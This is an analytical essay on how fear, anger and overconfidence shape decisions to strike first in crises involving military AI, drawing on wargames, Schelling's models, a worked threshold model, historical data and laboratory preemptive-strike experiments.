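# Fear, anger and overconfidence in crises involving military AI: what makes decision-makers strike first

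## Preemption, emotion and the AI systems used in war

In a military crisis, leaders on each side must choose between holding back and striking first. Fear, anger and overconfidence can affect that choice, and artificial intelligence increasingly can too. Armed forces now use software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets. Their staffs consult language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in text. Some of their weapons can fire without a person approving the shot.

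Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, wrote a wargame about such a crisis, set in 2026. An American carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier with its escorts) is close to the Taiwan Strait. Small Chinese maritime militia boats crowd the American ships, while Chinese fighters fly overhead, lock their missile systems on to the ships and then unlock them. Someone on the boats fires light weapons at a US helicopter, apparently without hitting it, and the American commander decides not to shoot back. By now the crews have more to do than they can manage, and their manually operated defences react too slowly for the number of threats.

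The group also carries a new AI defence system that nobody has used in a crisis. It links the weapons of all the ships, separates friend from foe and ranks the targets. It can run with a human in the loop, where it cannot fire until a person approves, or fire by itself, which makes the group 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. The commander asks Washington for permission to switch it on. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order.

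### Four terms

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) begins with two real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia escalated by launching air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The loss of the drone could have led to a similar response but didn't, so escalation depends a good deal on how people interpret a loss.

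Preemption means attacking because one expects to be attacked very soon. If the American commander sank the militia boats because a fighter had locked on and a missile seemed seconds away, that would be preemption. Preventive war means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous years later. One could start in the wargame, where Washington has promised Taiwan missiles that American analysts think would make a Chinese invasion much less likely to succeed. A Chinese government that invaded before the missiles arrived would be fighting a preventive war, even if it expected no attack.

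Official language often blurs preemption and prevention. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and CENTCOM, the American command for the region, describes its part of the campaign in *Operation Epic Fury*, which gives the aim as dismantling the regime's security apparatus, with priority for places that pose "an imminent threat". The word "imminent" suggests preemption, but dismantling a security apparatus fits prevention at least as well. Whether the war was preemptive or preventive depends on what American and Israeli leaders expected Iran to do in the following days, and a press statement cannot establish that.

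Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Two fleets that could each absorb a first salvo and still return it in full would be in a stable crisis, even if their crews hated each other. The carrier group off Taiwan is worse placed, because its crewed defences may not cope with an attack and every minute of waiting carries some risk. A side's first-strike advantage is how much better off it is if it strikes first than if it is struck first, and most formal accounts of preemption are based on this quantity. It is not obvious whether the AI system would make a first strike more or less likely. A faster defence makes it safer to wait, but the Chinese side may see that speed as preparation for an attack.

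### Warning, advising and firing

In a crisis, AI can help with warning and targeting, advise the people who decide, and fire weapons. These are different jobs, and people who argue about "military AI" often have different ones in mind. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, sort military AI by two related criteria: whether the system takes a direct part in killing, and how much of the decision people hand over to it.

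Militaries make heavy use of AI for warning and targeting support. The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user selects a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that did this work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

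Such systems can also provide warnings. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes decision-support software that alerts an air defender to possible airborne threats, or a regional commander to unusual behaviour by an adversary.

The campaign against Iran is the largest public case. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. By 9 April the count had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", though DefenseScoop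 noted that he did not name the AI tools it was using.

Strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children; Klare had put it at over 170 in May. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. How much each contributed is still unknown, because by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. The war was still going on then, with Iran striking American forces in the region and few tankers risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That would be a kind of overconfidence, but it is one expert's reading, and nobody measured how confident the leaders were.

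These accounts describe the use of AI after President Trump ordered the attack, and they contain no evidence that an AI system helped him decide on it. The campaign may still affect future decisions to attack, since a government that can hit 1,000 targets in a day might expect to gain more by striking first. This is an inference from the numbers, and no one has tested it on decision-makers.

Military staffs already use advice from AI, but its use by top leaders is mostly hypothetical. Maven includes language models, which until 2026 came from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Interpreting intentions is central to any decision about preemption. But the users in the public accounts are analysts, planners and military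 staffs, up to the Joint Staff in the Pentagon, and there is no public record of a language model advising a president on whether to strike first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco pose the use of these systems for higher-level decisions as a "what if" and leave it to a later paper.

Firing is the oldest of the three jobs. In the 1980s the United States deployed Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators activate that mode. Jungherr and colleagues write that autonomous drones and ground robots have become an important feature of the war in Ukraine. "Autonomous" can mean that a drone steers itself or that it picks its own target. A partial nuclear precedent is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system built by the Soviet Union. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs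 of a nuclear attack. Some form of it may still be active.

There is now an open political dispute over how far to go in this direction. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in response. A single AI that runs every defensive weapon in a carrier group, like the one in the wargame, is still hypothetical.

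### Fear, anger and overconfidence

*The Role of Emotions in Military Strategy* defines emotions as stimulated feelings that shape thought and behaviour. The stimulus is something a person cares about, and the emotion depends on how the person interprets it. The same event is likely to frighten someone who sees it as a threat but may excite someone who sees it as an opportunity.

Fear motivates people to seek security, which they may do by freezing, fleeing, fighting or befriending the source of the threat. Fear alone therefore does not predict whether a government will strike first or back down.

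Anger is a response to a wrong and is directed at the person or state that did it. Lin-Greenberg, summarising earlier research, links anger to a desire for revenge and a greater willingness to take risks to get it. Anger in this account usually seeks punishment for a past injury, whereas strategists justify retaliation by arguing that a firm response might prevent future attacks. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice because both can lead to the same air strike.

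Overconfidence means rating one's abilities or chances too high, or holding a belief with more certainty than the evidence allows. It isn't an emotion, though discussions of war often mention it alongside emotions. The two forms don't always occur together, since a general may estimate the odds of success modestly and still be far too sure of the estimate. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution said in an interview with the institution that, in a wargame series on cyber operations and nuclear weapons, she found that misplaced confidence produced the escalatory dynamics, while uncertainty and fear did not.

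Psychologists also distinguish integral emotions, which the crisis itself causes, from incidental ones, which a person brings into it from elsewhere. A commander's fear when a missile system locks on to the ship is integral. Lingering anger about something that happened ashore the week before is incidental, but it can still affect the decision. The distinction matters for research because an integral emotion arrives together with information. The missile lock frightens the crew and also gives them good reason to expect an attack, so if they then fire, an observer cannot tell whether the fear or the reason led them to do it. An experimenter can isolate the effect of fear by frightening people with something unrelated before presenting the crisis, but that kind of fear may matter less in a real crisis.

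An ambiguity in the word "fear" underlies this and causes a lot of confusion in writing about preemption. When strategists write that a state attacked out of fear, they often mean that its leaders expected an attack, a belief that a person can hold calmly. Psychologists mean a feeling, which a person can have while knowing that an attack is unlikely. Preemption as defined above requires only the expectation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the feeling also makes preemption more likely.

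### How researchers study the choice

Leaders rarely have to decide whether to strike first, and nobody can rerun a real crisis with calmer people in charge. Researchers therefore build small artificial versions of the decision, and most of the evidence comes from three kinds.

In a preemptive strike game, played in a laboratory for money, each of two players can pay a small sum to inflict a large loss on the other and disarm them. If neither strikes, both keep what they have. Striking costs money and earns none, so players who strike are probably trying to protect themselves from the other player, though they may be acting out of spite. The choices have real consequences, and the experimenter controls what the players know. But the stakes are small and the players have no country to protect, so the game can show that a motive exists without showing how strongly it would influence leaders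 in a real crisis.

A survey experiment gives many people a short written scenario, with some detail that differs between groups. Lin-Greenberg asked 158 American military officers how to respond after a rival shot down a US aircraft. Some read that it was a drone and others that it had a pilot aboard, and they chose from five responses that ranged from no action to a limited air strike. Officers were randomly assigned to a version, so the groups should be alike in age, experience and hawkishness. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the detail that varied.

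Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found, against their own expectation, that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. Perhaps these people think that if a technology is dangerous, their country needs to have it. An ordinary survey cannot confirm this, however large it is, because it does not assign respondents their worries. A survey experiment solves that problem, but each person still answers alone, from a fixed list, with no colleague to object.

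Players in a wargame hear objections from their colleagues. Schneider and two co-authors define a wargame by its human players, rules, consequences and immersive scenario. Most wargames are run only once, so their results can't be compared across teams. An experimental wargame runs the same scenario with many teams and randomly varies the information they receive. In Lin-Greenberg's version, 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan a response to the shootdown of a crewed aircraft or a drone. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Note-takers recorded the discussions, which provide evidence of the teams' reasons as well as their choices.

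Players in a team sway one another, though, so the 28 people yield only seven observations. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven teams lose a crewed aircraft. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three teams would have called for air strikes anyway, luck alone would produce Lin-Greenberg's result one time in 35, or about 3 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent that researchers conventionally accept. But if one of the drone teams had also voted to strike, perhaps because of a single forceful colonel, the chance would rise to four in 35, or about 11 per cent. Lin-Greenberg says that such small samples rule out statistical inference, and he ran the survey experiment partly to make up for it.

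Some series of games are larger. Lamparth and colleagues had 214 experts in 48 teams, but they used four versions of the opening scenario, so about a dozen teams played each one. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's cyber and nuclear games had 580 players in about 115 teams and took three years.

Even in wargames with many players, the players have nothing real to lose and may take more risks than they would in office. The results also depend on who plays. When Schneider ran one game in South America, officers there were more willing than NATO players to use counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons and command systems, above all nuclear ones. She suspects this is because NATO officers have spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability.

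### Two literatures that rarely meet

Researchers have mostly studied emotion in war and AI in war separately. *Revisiting the Emotion–Risk Interaction*, for example, reports five experiments with 4,559 participants that induced anger and fear, varied the risk of casualties and measured support for war, but did not involve AI. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a survey experiment in several countries on what people will accept from such weapons. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two studies in which random advice from a robot reduced people's accuracy at identifying threats by about 20 per cent. The introduction to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* refers to crises that are as much about fear as about reason, but its wargames varied the players' knowledge rather than their emotions.

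A few studies come close to testing how emotion affects decisions to strike first when AI is involved. Lin-Greenberg varied whether teams lost a drone or a crew and looked for emotion in the transcripts, where only the teams that had lost a drone made jokes. But the drones were remotely piloted, the scenario included no AI, and he did not assign participants to feel particular emotions. In *Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024), an AI assistant gave its opinion on moral dilemmas, for some participants with animated speech balloons that expressed anger or sadness. The emotion was displayed by the AI, however, and the dilemmas were not military crises. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a conference paper from April 2026, varied how threatened Americans felt in a scenario of AI-enabled warfare, but asked them about moral responsibility for civilian deaths, not about striking first.

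No experiment seems to have varied both the decision-maker's emotion and the role of AI within one military crisis. The simplest design would have four groups, with frightened and calm participants each receiving a warning from either an AI system or a human officer. Separate studies of emotion and AI can't replace this experiment. Suppose that fear makes people readier to strike, and that people are slower to act on a machine's warning than on a person's. A frightened commander might then trust the machine's warning because it confirms the fear, or distrust it even more because the stakes are so high. Both reactions are plausible, and they lead to opposite predictions about who fires first.

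## When striking first looks worthwhile

Most theories of preemption go back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy for the RAND Corporation. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two leaders who both prefer peace could still reason their way into a war. His example, as printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think that the householder expects him to shoot, and each further layer of this reasoning seems to add a reason to fire.

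### Does fear multiply?

Schelling found that striking first does not look worthwhile to two sides that calculate calmly. He set up a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one minus 0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Neither side would attack for gain, since peace is worth more than victory. He then added a chance that each side attacks anyway, through madness, error or a secret preference for war, and assumed that both sides know these chances. What a side should do depends on whether the other's chance is above or below a limit, which is 50 per cent for these values. With a 20 per cent chance on each side, neither chooses to attack and the danger stays at 20 per cent. With 80 per cent on one side and 20 per cent on the other, the more reliable side attacks in self-defence, and the less reliable one, knowing this, attacks too.

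So the layers of suspicion give neither side any extra reason to strike. Either the original danger is large enough to justify a strike by itself, or both sides can see that it isn't.

Schelling did find two ways to restore the spiral. In the first, the householder may fire without deciding to, and the more frightened he is, the more likely this becomes. The burglar sees him trembling and gets nervous himself, which frightens the householder further. In the second, each side relies on a fallible warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly react to weaker evidence. That makes war by false alarm more likely, so its rival has reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

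Nobody in the second story is afraid, yet both governments end up in more danger. They would even do better to agree to have no warning systems if they were equally unlikely to attack on purpose and neither valued victory above peace. A spiral between well-informed governments therefore requires people or machines that are too quick to react, in addition to calculation about the enemy's motives.

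### A threshold for striking

The following is a teaching model with invented numbers. It is simpler than Schelling's, and nobody has fitted it to real decisions.

Suppose a leader believes that striking first would cost C, counting everything that follows: retaliation by whatever the enemy has left, the war itself, the anger of allies. Suffering the enemy's first strike would cost D, and the leader puts the chance of that strike at q. Punishing the enemy is worth R to the leader, apart from any safety it brings. Holding back then has an expected cost of q times D, while striking costs C less R. The leader does better to strike when

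qD + R > C

so the threshold is q = (C − R)/D.

If C = 60, D = 100 and R = 0, the threshold is 0.6, and a leader who sees a 50 per cent chance of attack waits. Anger raises R, the value of punishing the enemy. If R rises to 20, the threshold falls to 0.4, and a leader with the same intelligence about the enemy strikes. At R = 60 the threshold would be zero, and the leader would strike as punishment rather than preemption, even if the enemy had no plan to attack.

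Overconfidence lowers a leader's estimate of C. A leader who expects the strike to destroy most of the enemy's weapons may put its cost at 30 when the true figure is 60. With R back at 0, this lowers the threshold to 0.3, even though the enemy is no more dangerous than before. A leader who was both angry and overconfident by these amounts would strike at a 10 per cent chance of attack.

Fear raises q without changing the threshold. If a frightened leader's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, it crosses the old threshold of 0.6. This is a simplification, because fear could also make a leader dread the war that a strike would start, which would raise C. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

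An outsider who sees only the attack can't tell whether fear, anger or overconfidence led to it, though the remedies differ. Evidence that the enemy is standing down may be enough to stop a frightened leader from striking. It has less effect on an angry leader, who needs less danger to justify a strike. An overconfident leader mainly needs a better estimate of what their own side would lose by striking.

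### Fear on both sides

To bring in the other side, let each government's fear feed the other's, so that

q(next) = 0.05 + kq

Here 0.05 is the chance that the enemy would attack even if it were not afraid, and k is the share of one side's fear that is added to the other's next estimate. Whenever k is below 1, q settles at 0.05/(1 − k). When k is 0.5, for example, q goes from 0.05 to 0.075 to 0.0875 and settles at 0.1. In the table, q starts at zero, and the thresholds are again 0.6 for a calm leader, 0.4 for an angry one and 0.3 for an overconfident one.

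| k | Where q ends up | Who strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Nobody |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | The overconfident leader (round 9) and the angry one (round 16) |
| 0.92 | 0.625 | All three |
| 1 | Certainty, after 20 rounds | All three |

The initial danger is 5 per cent in every row. A little extra nervousness has a small effect when k is low but a large one when k is near 1. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.92 is enough to make even the calm leader attack. Schelling's equations for warning systems behave similarly. They settle only if the product of the two sides' reactions to each other is less than 1.

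The equation also assumes that nerves, sensitive alarms and ignorance of the other side affect decisions, and k represents their effect. By Schelling's first argument, k would be zero for two calculating leaders who knew each other's thresholds. A "round" has no fixed length. If AI shortened it from hours to minutes, q would eventually reach the same value, but people would have less time to step in before it did.

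### How AI could change the terms

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviews the arguments for and against the view that AI makes first strikes more attractive. He finds no evidence that could settle the question, because armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear operations. Much of the debate is about second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. If the enemy is certain to have this capability, C is so large that a first strike makes no sense at any value of q.

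States protect this capability largely by hiding it on mobile trucks and submarines. Drones could watch the trucks continuously, while algorithms combine data from many sensors fast enough to track them almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass. A state that could find most of its rival's weapons would expect less retaliation, so its C would fall. The rival's D would rise because a first strike might now disarm it, and the rival would also have good reason to raise q.

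An attacker who finds a missile truck may still fail to destroy it. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once and send the locations to its weapons, and that the trucks would have moved by the time the weapons arrived. Submarines are also hard to track, because underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the submarines' known routes would take an enormous number of sensors. An attacker who expected to destroy nine in ten launchers would still have to consider retaliation from the one that survived.

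Two former American officials disagreed about the risk to submarines in the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, but he could imagine even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines changing how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control with Russia at the State Department, is much more worried. He thinks nobody can count on hiding vessels hundreds of feet long over the next five to ten years. Horowitz accepts that the danger grows if AI and the related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. AI has already advanced faster than forecast in a 2017 survey he quotes, but the pace may depend on batteries and underwater communication, which are separate from AI.

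Schelling's game implies that a government can gain from being unable to surprise its enemy. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In his numbers, if each side's attack had only an even chance of achieving surprise, the most danger the two could tolerate would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. By this reasoning, a state should want its rival's missiles to be hard to find. Vaddi explains that this policy is difficult to follow because Washington wants other countries to have stable second-strike forces in peacetime but would want to find and destroy them in a nuclear war, so it won't give up the means of doing so.

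Speed could matter even if AI is kept out of nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to consider using nuclear weapons. They might adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands, or predelegation, which gives lower commanders launch authority in advance. Either measure makes the state harder to disarm, which lowers its D, but also gives the enemy a reason to raise q.

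There are good reasons to doubt that governments would rush into such postures. Nuclear planners already assume that the choice whether to use nuclear weapons will come when a conventional war is going badly, and a state that loses quickly still has its nuclear deterrent. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options. These reasons are weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share a command system, because an attack aimed at the conventional forces can then put the nuclear forces at risk.

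An attacker that can stop the order to fire does not need to destroy the missiles, so command systems are also targets. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) lists cyberattacks before launch, drone swarms, poisoned data and false signals among the threats. A leader who expects to lose contact with the forces faces a larger D and may want to use them early. Vaddi, however, thinks scholars may have focused a little too much on cyber vulnerabilities, because AI's role in nuclear decisions is still limited.

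One possible answer is to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter. Johnson accepts that this could be stabilising, because an enemy who knows that a machine will certainly hit back has little reason to attack, so the enemy's C goes up. But an accident or a forged signal could set off the same machine, and fear of that raises q for everyone. McGuire thinks the United States would gain little from automating, since it has planned for the loss of its leaders and expects its officers to carry out orders. Russia has more doubts about both, so it has a stronger motive to automate.

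AI has the best chance of making a crisis safer by improving warning. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and they might discover that the alarm was false. Better warning could lower q whenever no attack is coming. It could also lower k, because a government that trusts its sensors has less need to react to its rival's nervousness. And a state that is hard to surprise is a poor target, which raises the enemy's C. Schelling thought that the richer side might even pay to improve the other's alert system.

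The software's effect depends largely on which errors it reduces. If it misses fewer attacks only by reacting to weaker signs, it will also raise more false alarms. Schelling warned that some improvements in warning could lead both sides to accept more false alarms than before. Developers also have no large record of nuclear attacks to train the software on, so they would have to rely on simulated ones, and an enemy could try to deceive the resulting system. A system that reduced both missed attacks and false alarms would be a real gain, but it would be hard to show before a crisis that it did so.

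All the terms in the model are beliefs, so AI can lower a threshold without changing anything on the battlefield. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders before the First World War believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defender, and this belief helped to hurry them into war. According to the same commentary, there is a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first in every kind of conventional war. One historical parallel doesn't prove much, but the mechanism is the same as with the overconfident leader's mistaken C of 30, and it could affect a whole government at once.

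Horowitz expects the outcome to depend on how secure a state already feels. Governments that trust their second-strike forces have little reason to risk using unreliable AI, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation tempting. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers have another reason to automate. He also thinks the risk is greatest when a technology is new and people trust it too much. If he is right, the riskiest uses of AI would come first in the states that most fear a first strike. He presents this as a prediction to be tested in the coming years.

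### Why preemptive wars are rare

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars and found hardly any, though one might think tense crises would often lead to them if expected losses were all that mattered. An essay from the Carnegie Council puts his count for the past century at three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. Some scholars deny that even the 1967 war was preemptive.

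Reiter's explanation is that a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies, foreign aid and support at home, so it often gives up a military advantage to avoid the blame. In October 1973, for example, Israel's leaders learned some hours ahead that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but Prime Minister Golda Meir decided against a preemptive air strike, largely because she would need American help.

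In the teaching model, these costs belong in C. Adding a political cost of 50 to the military cost of 60 raises C to 110, which is more than D. No amount of fear would then make a calculating leader strike, because preempting even a certain attack would be worse than suffering it. Anger still could if R were large enough. Reiter's finding is compatible with the model, but it suggests that thresholds in real crises are usually much higher than 0.6.

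A bargaining argument leads to a similar conclusion. War is costly, so there is normally a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that a first-strike advantage shrinks this range and causes a preemptive war only when it outweighs the costs of war, which rarely happens. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each 15. Each will accept any share above 35, so every split from 35–65 to 65–35 avoids war. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, each can expect 45 from a surprise attack, so only splits between 45 and 55 are left, and at 15 points there is no range left.

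This is also a reply to Reiter. An advantage of 10 points would not cause a preemptive war by itself, but it leaves negotiators only a third of the bargaining range they had, and a dispute over something else might then prevent a settlement. A count of preemptive wars would miss that effect.

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) gives a much larger figure, classing about 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 as preemptive, preventive or both. The share ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Lindley counts a war when a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, and his data do not record how soon the first state expected to be attacked. Most of his 23 or so cases could therefore be preventive wars, which the Carnegie Council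 essay also calls common. His coding also infers motive from the kind of state that attacked, so it is weak evidence about what any leader feared.

By Lindley's figures, the states in this group had, on average, less than half the power of those they attacked, whereas states that went to war to change the existing order had at least twice the power of their victims. Lindley reads this as a sign of desperation. In terms of the model, these governments may have thought that waiting would be worse than war, even though they probably did not expect their losses in a war to be small.

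Another objection is that people remember such wars selectively. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, argues that people don't like to admit that dictators may have feared their neighbours or that democracies planned to start wars. Its examples include British talk of "Copenhagening" enemy fleets and Polish and French thinking about a preventive war against Hitler. It adds that an attack which heads off a threat may destroy the evidence that the threat was real. But these points concern anticipatory war in general, and several of the examples are plans that nobody carried out, so they add little to the count of wars that began because a leader expected an attack within days.

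So Reiter's result holds up fairly well for preemption in the narrow sense, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because one of the three wars was the First World War. The share of wars that were preemptive also doesn't show how dangerous crises are. To judge that, we would need to know how often leaders seriously considered striking first and how close they came.

### What the model leaves out

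The leader in the model can only strike or wait, but real leaders can also put forces on alert or delegate authority to fire, as many teams in nuclear wargames do instead of attacking. Like launch on warning, an alert protects the side that orders it but may frighten an enemy who sees the bombers disperse, so a single q cannot represent both effects.

This account also leaves out time. Schelling considered a version in which the two sides take turns, so that small risks add up. If the chance of attack stays at 5 per cent a day, the chance of an attack within 18 days is just over 60 per cent. A calm leader who knew these figures and expected the crisis to last that long would strike on the first day rather than the eighteenth, but would wait if they expected the crisis to end within a few days.

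A cabinet may contain people with different thresholds, so a rise in q changes the number of votes for war before it changes the decision. Schelling noticed that this can restart the spiral even among rational people, if chance affects who is present for the decision. The preemptive strike game leaves out these complications, so it tests the basic motive more cleanly but represents a government less accurately.

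The model also leaves out diplomacy. The householder and the burglar can't easily talk, but Schelling remarks that if they could, and could check that they had understood each other, an informal promise not to shoot would be enough. Neither would have a reason to break it, because both would most prefer that neither shoots. This holds only while each knows how likely the other is to shoot regardless, and while both value peace more than a successful surprise attack.

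## Fear and the decision to attack first

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether people will attack a stranger who has nothing to gain by attacking them. In their preemptive strike game, two players sit at separate computers, and each starts with 1,500 yen (less than 20 US dollars). Each has 60 seconds to decide whether to press a red button on the screen, without seeing what the other is doing.

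If neither player presses their button, both keep their 1,500 yen. If one presses, that player pays 100 yen and the other loses 1,000, so they finish with 1,400 and 500. The strike also disables the victim's button, so the victim cannot retaliate. If both press, only the faster press counts.

The first-strike advantage is 900 yen, which is how much better off a player ends up by striking first than by being struck. In the threshold model, C is 100, D is 1,000 and R is 0 for a player who cares only about their own money. Such a player should strike if they believe the chance of being attacked is above 100/1,000, or 10 per cent.

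That figure assumes that the striker always presses first. If both players press at the start and each is equally likely to be faster, a striker will sometimes lose 1,000 yen anyway, and the threshold rises to 2C/(C + D), or about 18 per cent. Even then, a fairly mild suspicion is enough to make striking worthwhile. Half of the players pressed, almost all of them within the first second, so they had probably decided before the clock started.

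### Defence or spite

Some players might attack out of spite, since a successful strike leaves them 900 yen ahead of the victim. To separate spite from fear, Simunovic and colleagues ran a one-sided version in which only one of the two players could attack. That player has nothing to fear, but a spiteful one can do as much harm as before and is sure to succeed. If spite explained most attacks, they should have been about as common in this version. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports that only one player in 26 attacked, or 4 per cent.

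The comparison may not isolate the effect of fear. Most people would find it harder to justify hitting someone who can't hit back, so the one-sided version may reduce spiteful attacks as well as removing the danger. Asking attackers what they wanted helps separate the two motives. In 2017 Mifune and colleagues ran the game with 176 Japanese students and asked how satisfied each would be with peace and with a successful strike. Of the 34 who attacked, 17 rated peace higher, 12 rated the two equally and five rated the strike higher.

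Another approach is to offer players a harmless way to protect themselves. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, gave 140 Chinese university students 150 coins each to play a game in which striking cost the attacker 10 coins and the victim 100. As expected, more players attacked when both could strike (57 per cent) than when only they could, but 32 per cent still attacked someone who could not harm them. The instructions may partly explain this. They asked players to protect their coins and described the red strike button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which made no sense when the other player had no button.

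The students then played again with a blue button added. Pressing it cost both players 10 coins and prevented any attack. In the two-sided game, 46 per cent now pressed blue and only 13 per cent pressed red. A spiteful player would have stayed with red, because blue gives no lead over the other player. In the one-sided game, 17 per cent still pressed red, which was not significantly different statistically from the 13 per cent in the two-sided game. So some players do seem to attack whether or not they are in danger, but far fewer than attack when attacking is their only protection.

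### Groups, strangers and a hormone

If players attack because they expect an attack, they should attack more when the opponent seems more threatening. Researchers have tried several ways of making the opponent seem more threatening, but most failed.

Researchers have tested whether people are more likely to attack an outsider. Simunovic and colleagues divided 132 players into two groups by a trivial criterion, and 32 per cent attacked a member of the other group while 29 per cent attacked a member of their own, a difference well within chance. In their 2017 version, Mifune and colleagues grouped students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The students felt somewhat closer to their own group, but 19.3 per cent attacked in both conditions. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed. Both experiments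 also used trivial groupings, so the results may not apply to opponents with a history of war.

More surprisingly, players did not strike more often at groups of three than at individuals. People generally expect groups to be more aggressive, so Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had predicted in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that they would. They gave 399 students five minutes to decide, which the groups spent in discussion. The attack rates, calculated from the paper's test statistics, were 42 per cent for individuals facing an individual, 34 per cent for individuals facing a group, 44 per cent for groups facing a group and 72 per cent for groups facing an individual.

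The groups may have struck so often because they had more to lose. Each member of a losing group paid 400 yen, or 1,200 in all, while a lone player paid 400. Or they may have expected the lone player to panic and strike first. If so, they were wrong, because lone players facing a group struck least of all, even though they were in the most danger. Nearly three-quarters of the groups attacked. Neither fear of groups nor a correct calculation of the odds would explain why these lone players struck so rarely. They may have been intimidated, but nobody asked them whether they were.

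One experiment raised the attack rate by changing the player instead of the opponent. Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues (2019), in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, gave 122 students a nasal spray of either salt water or vasopressin, a hormone that regulates water in the body and helps control how some animals defend their territory. The students could not tell which spray they had received. Of those given vasopressin, 31 per cent attacked, compared with 14 per cent of those given salt water. When the students played in pairs against other pairs, the figures were 28 and 12.5 per cent, but with only 61 pairs this difference was statistically marginal.

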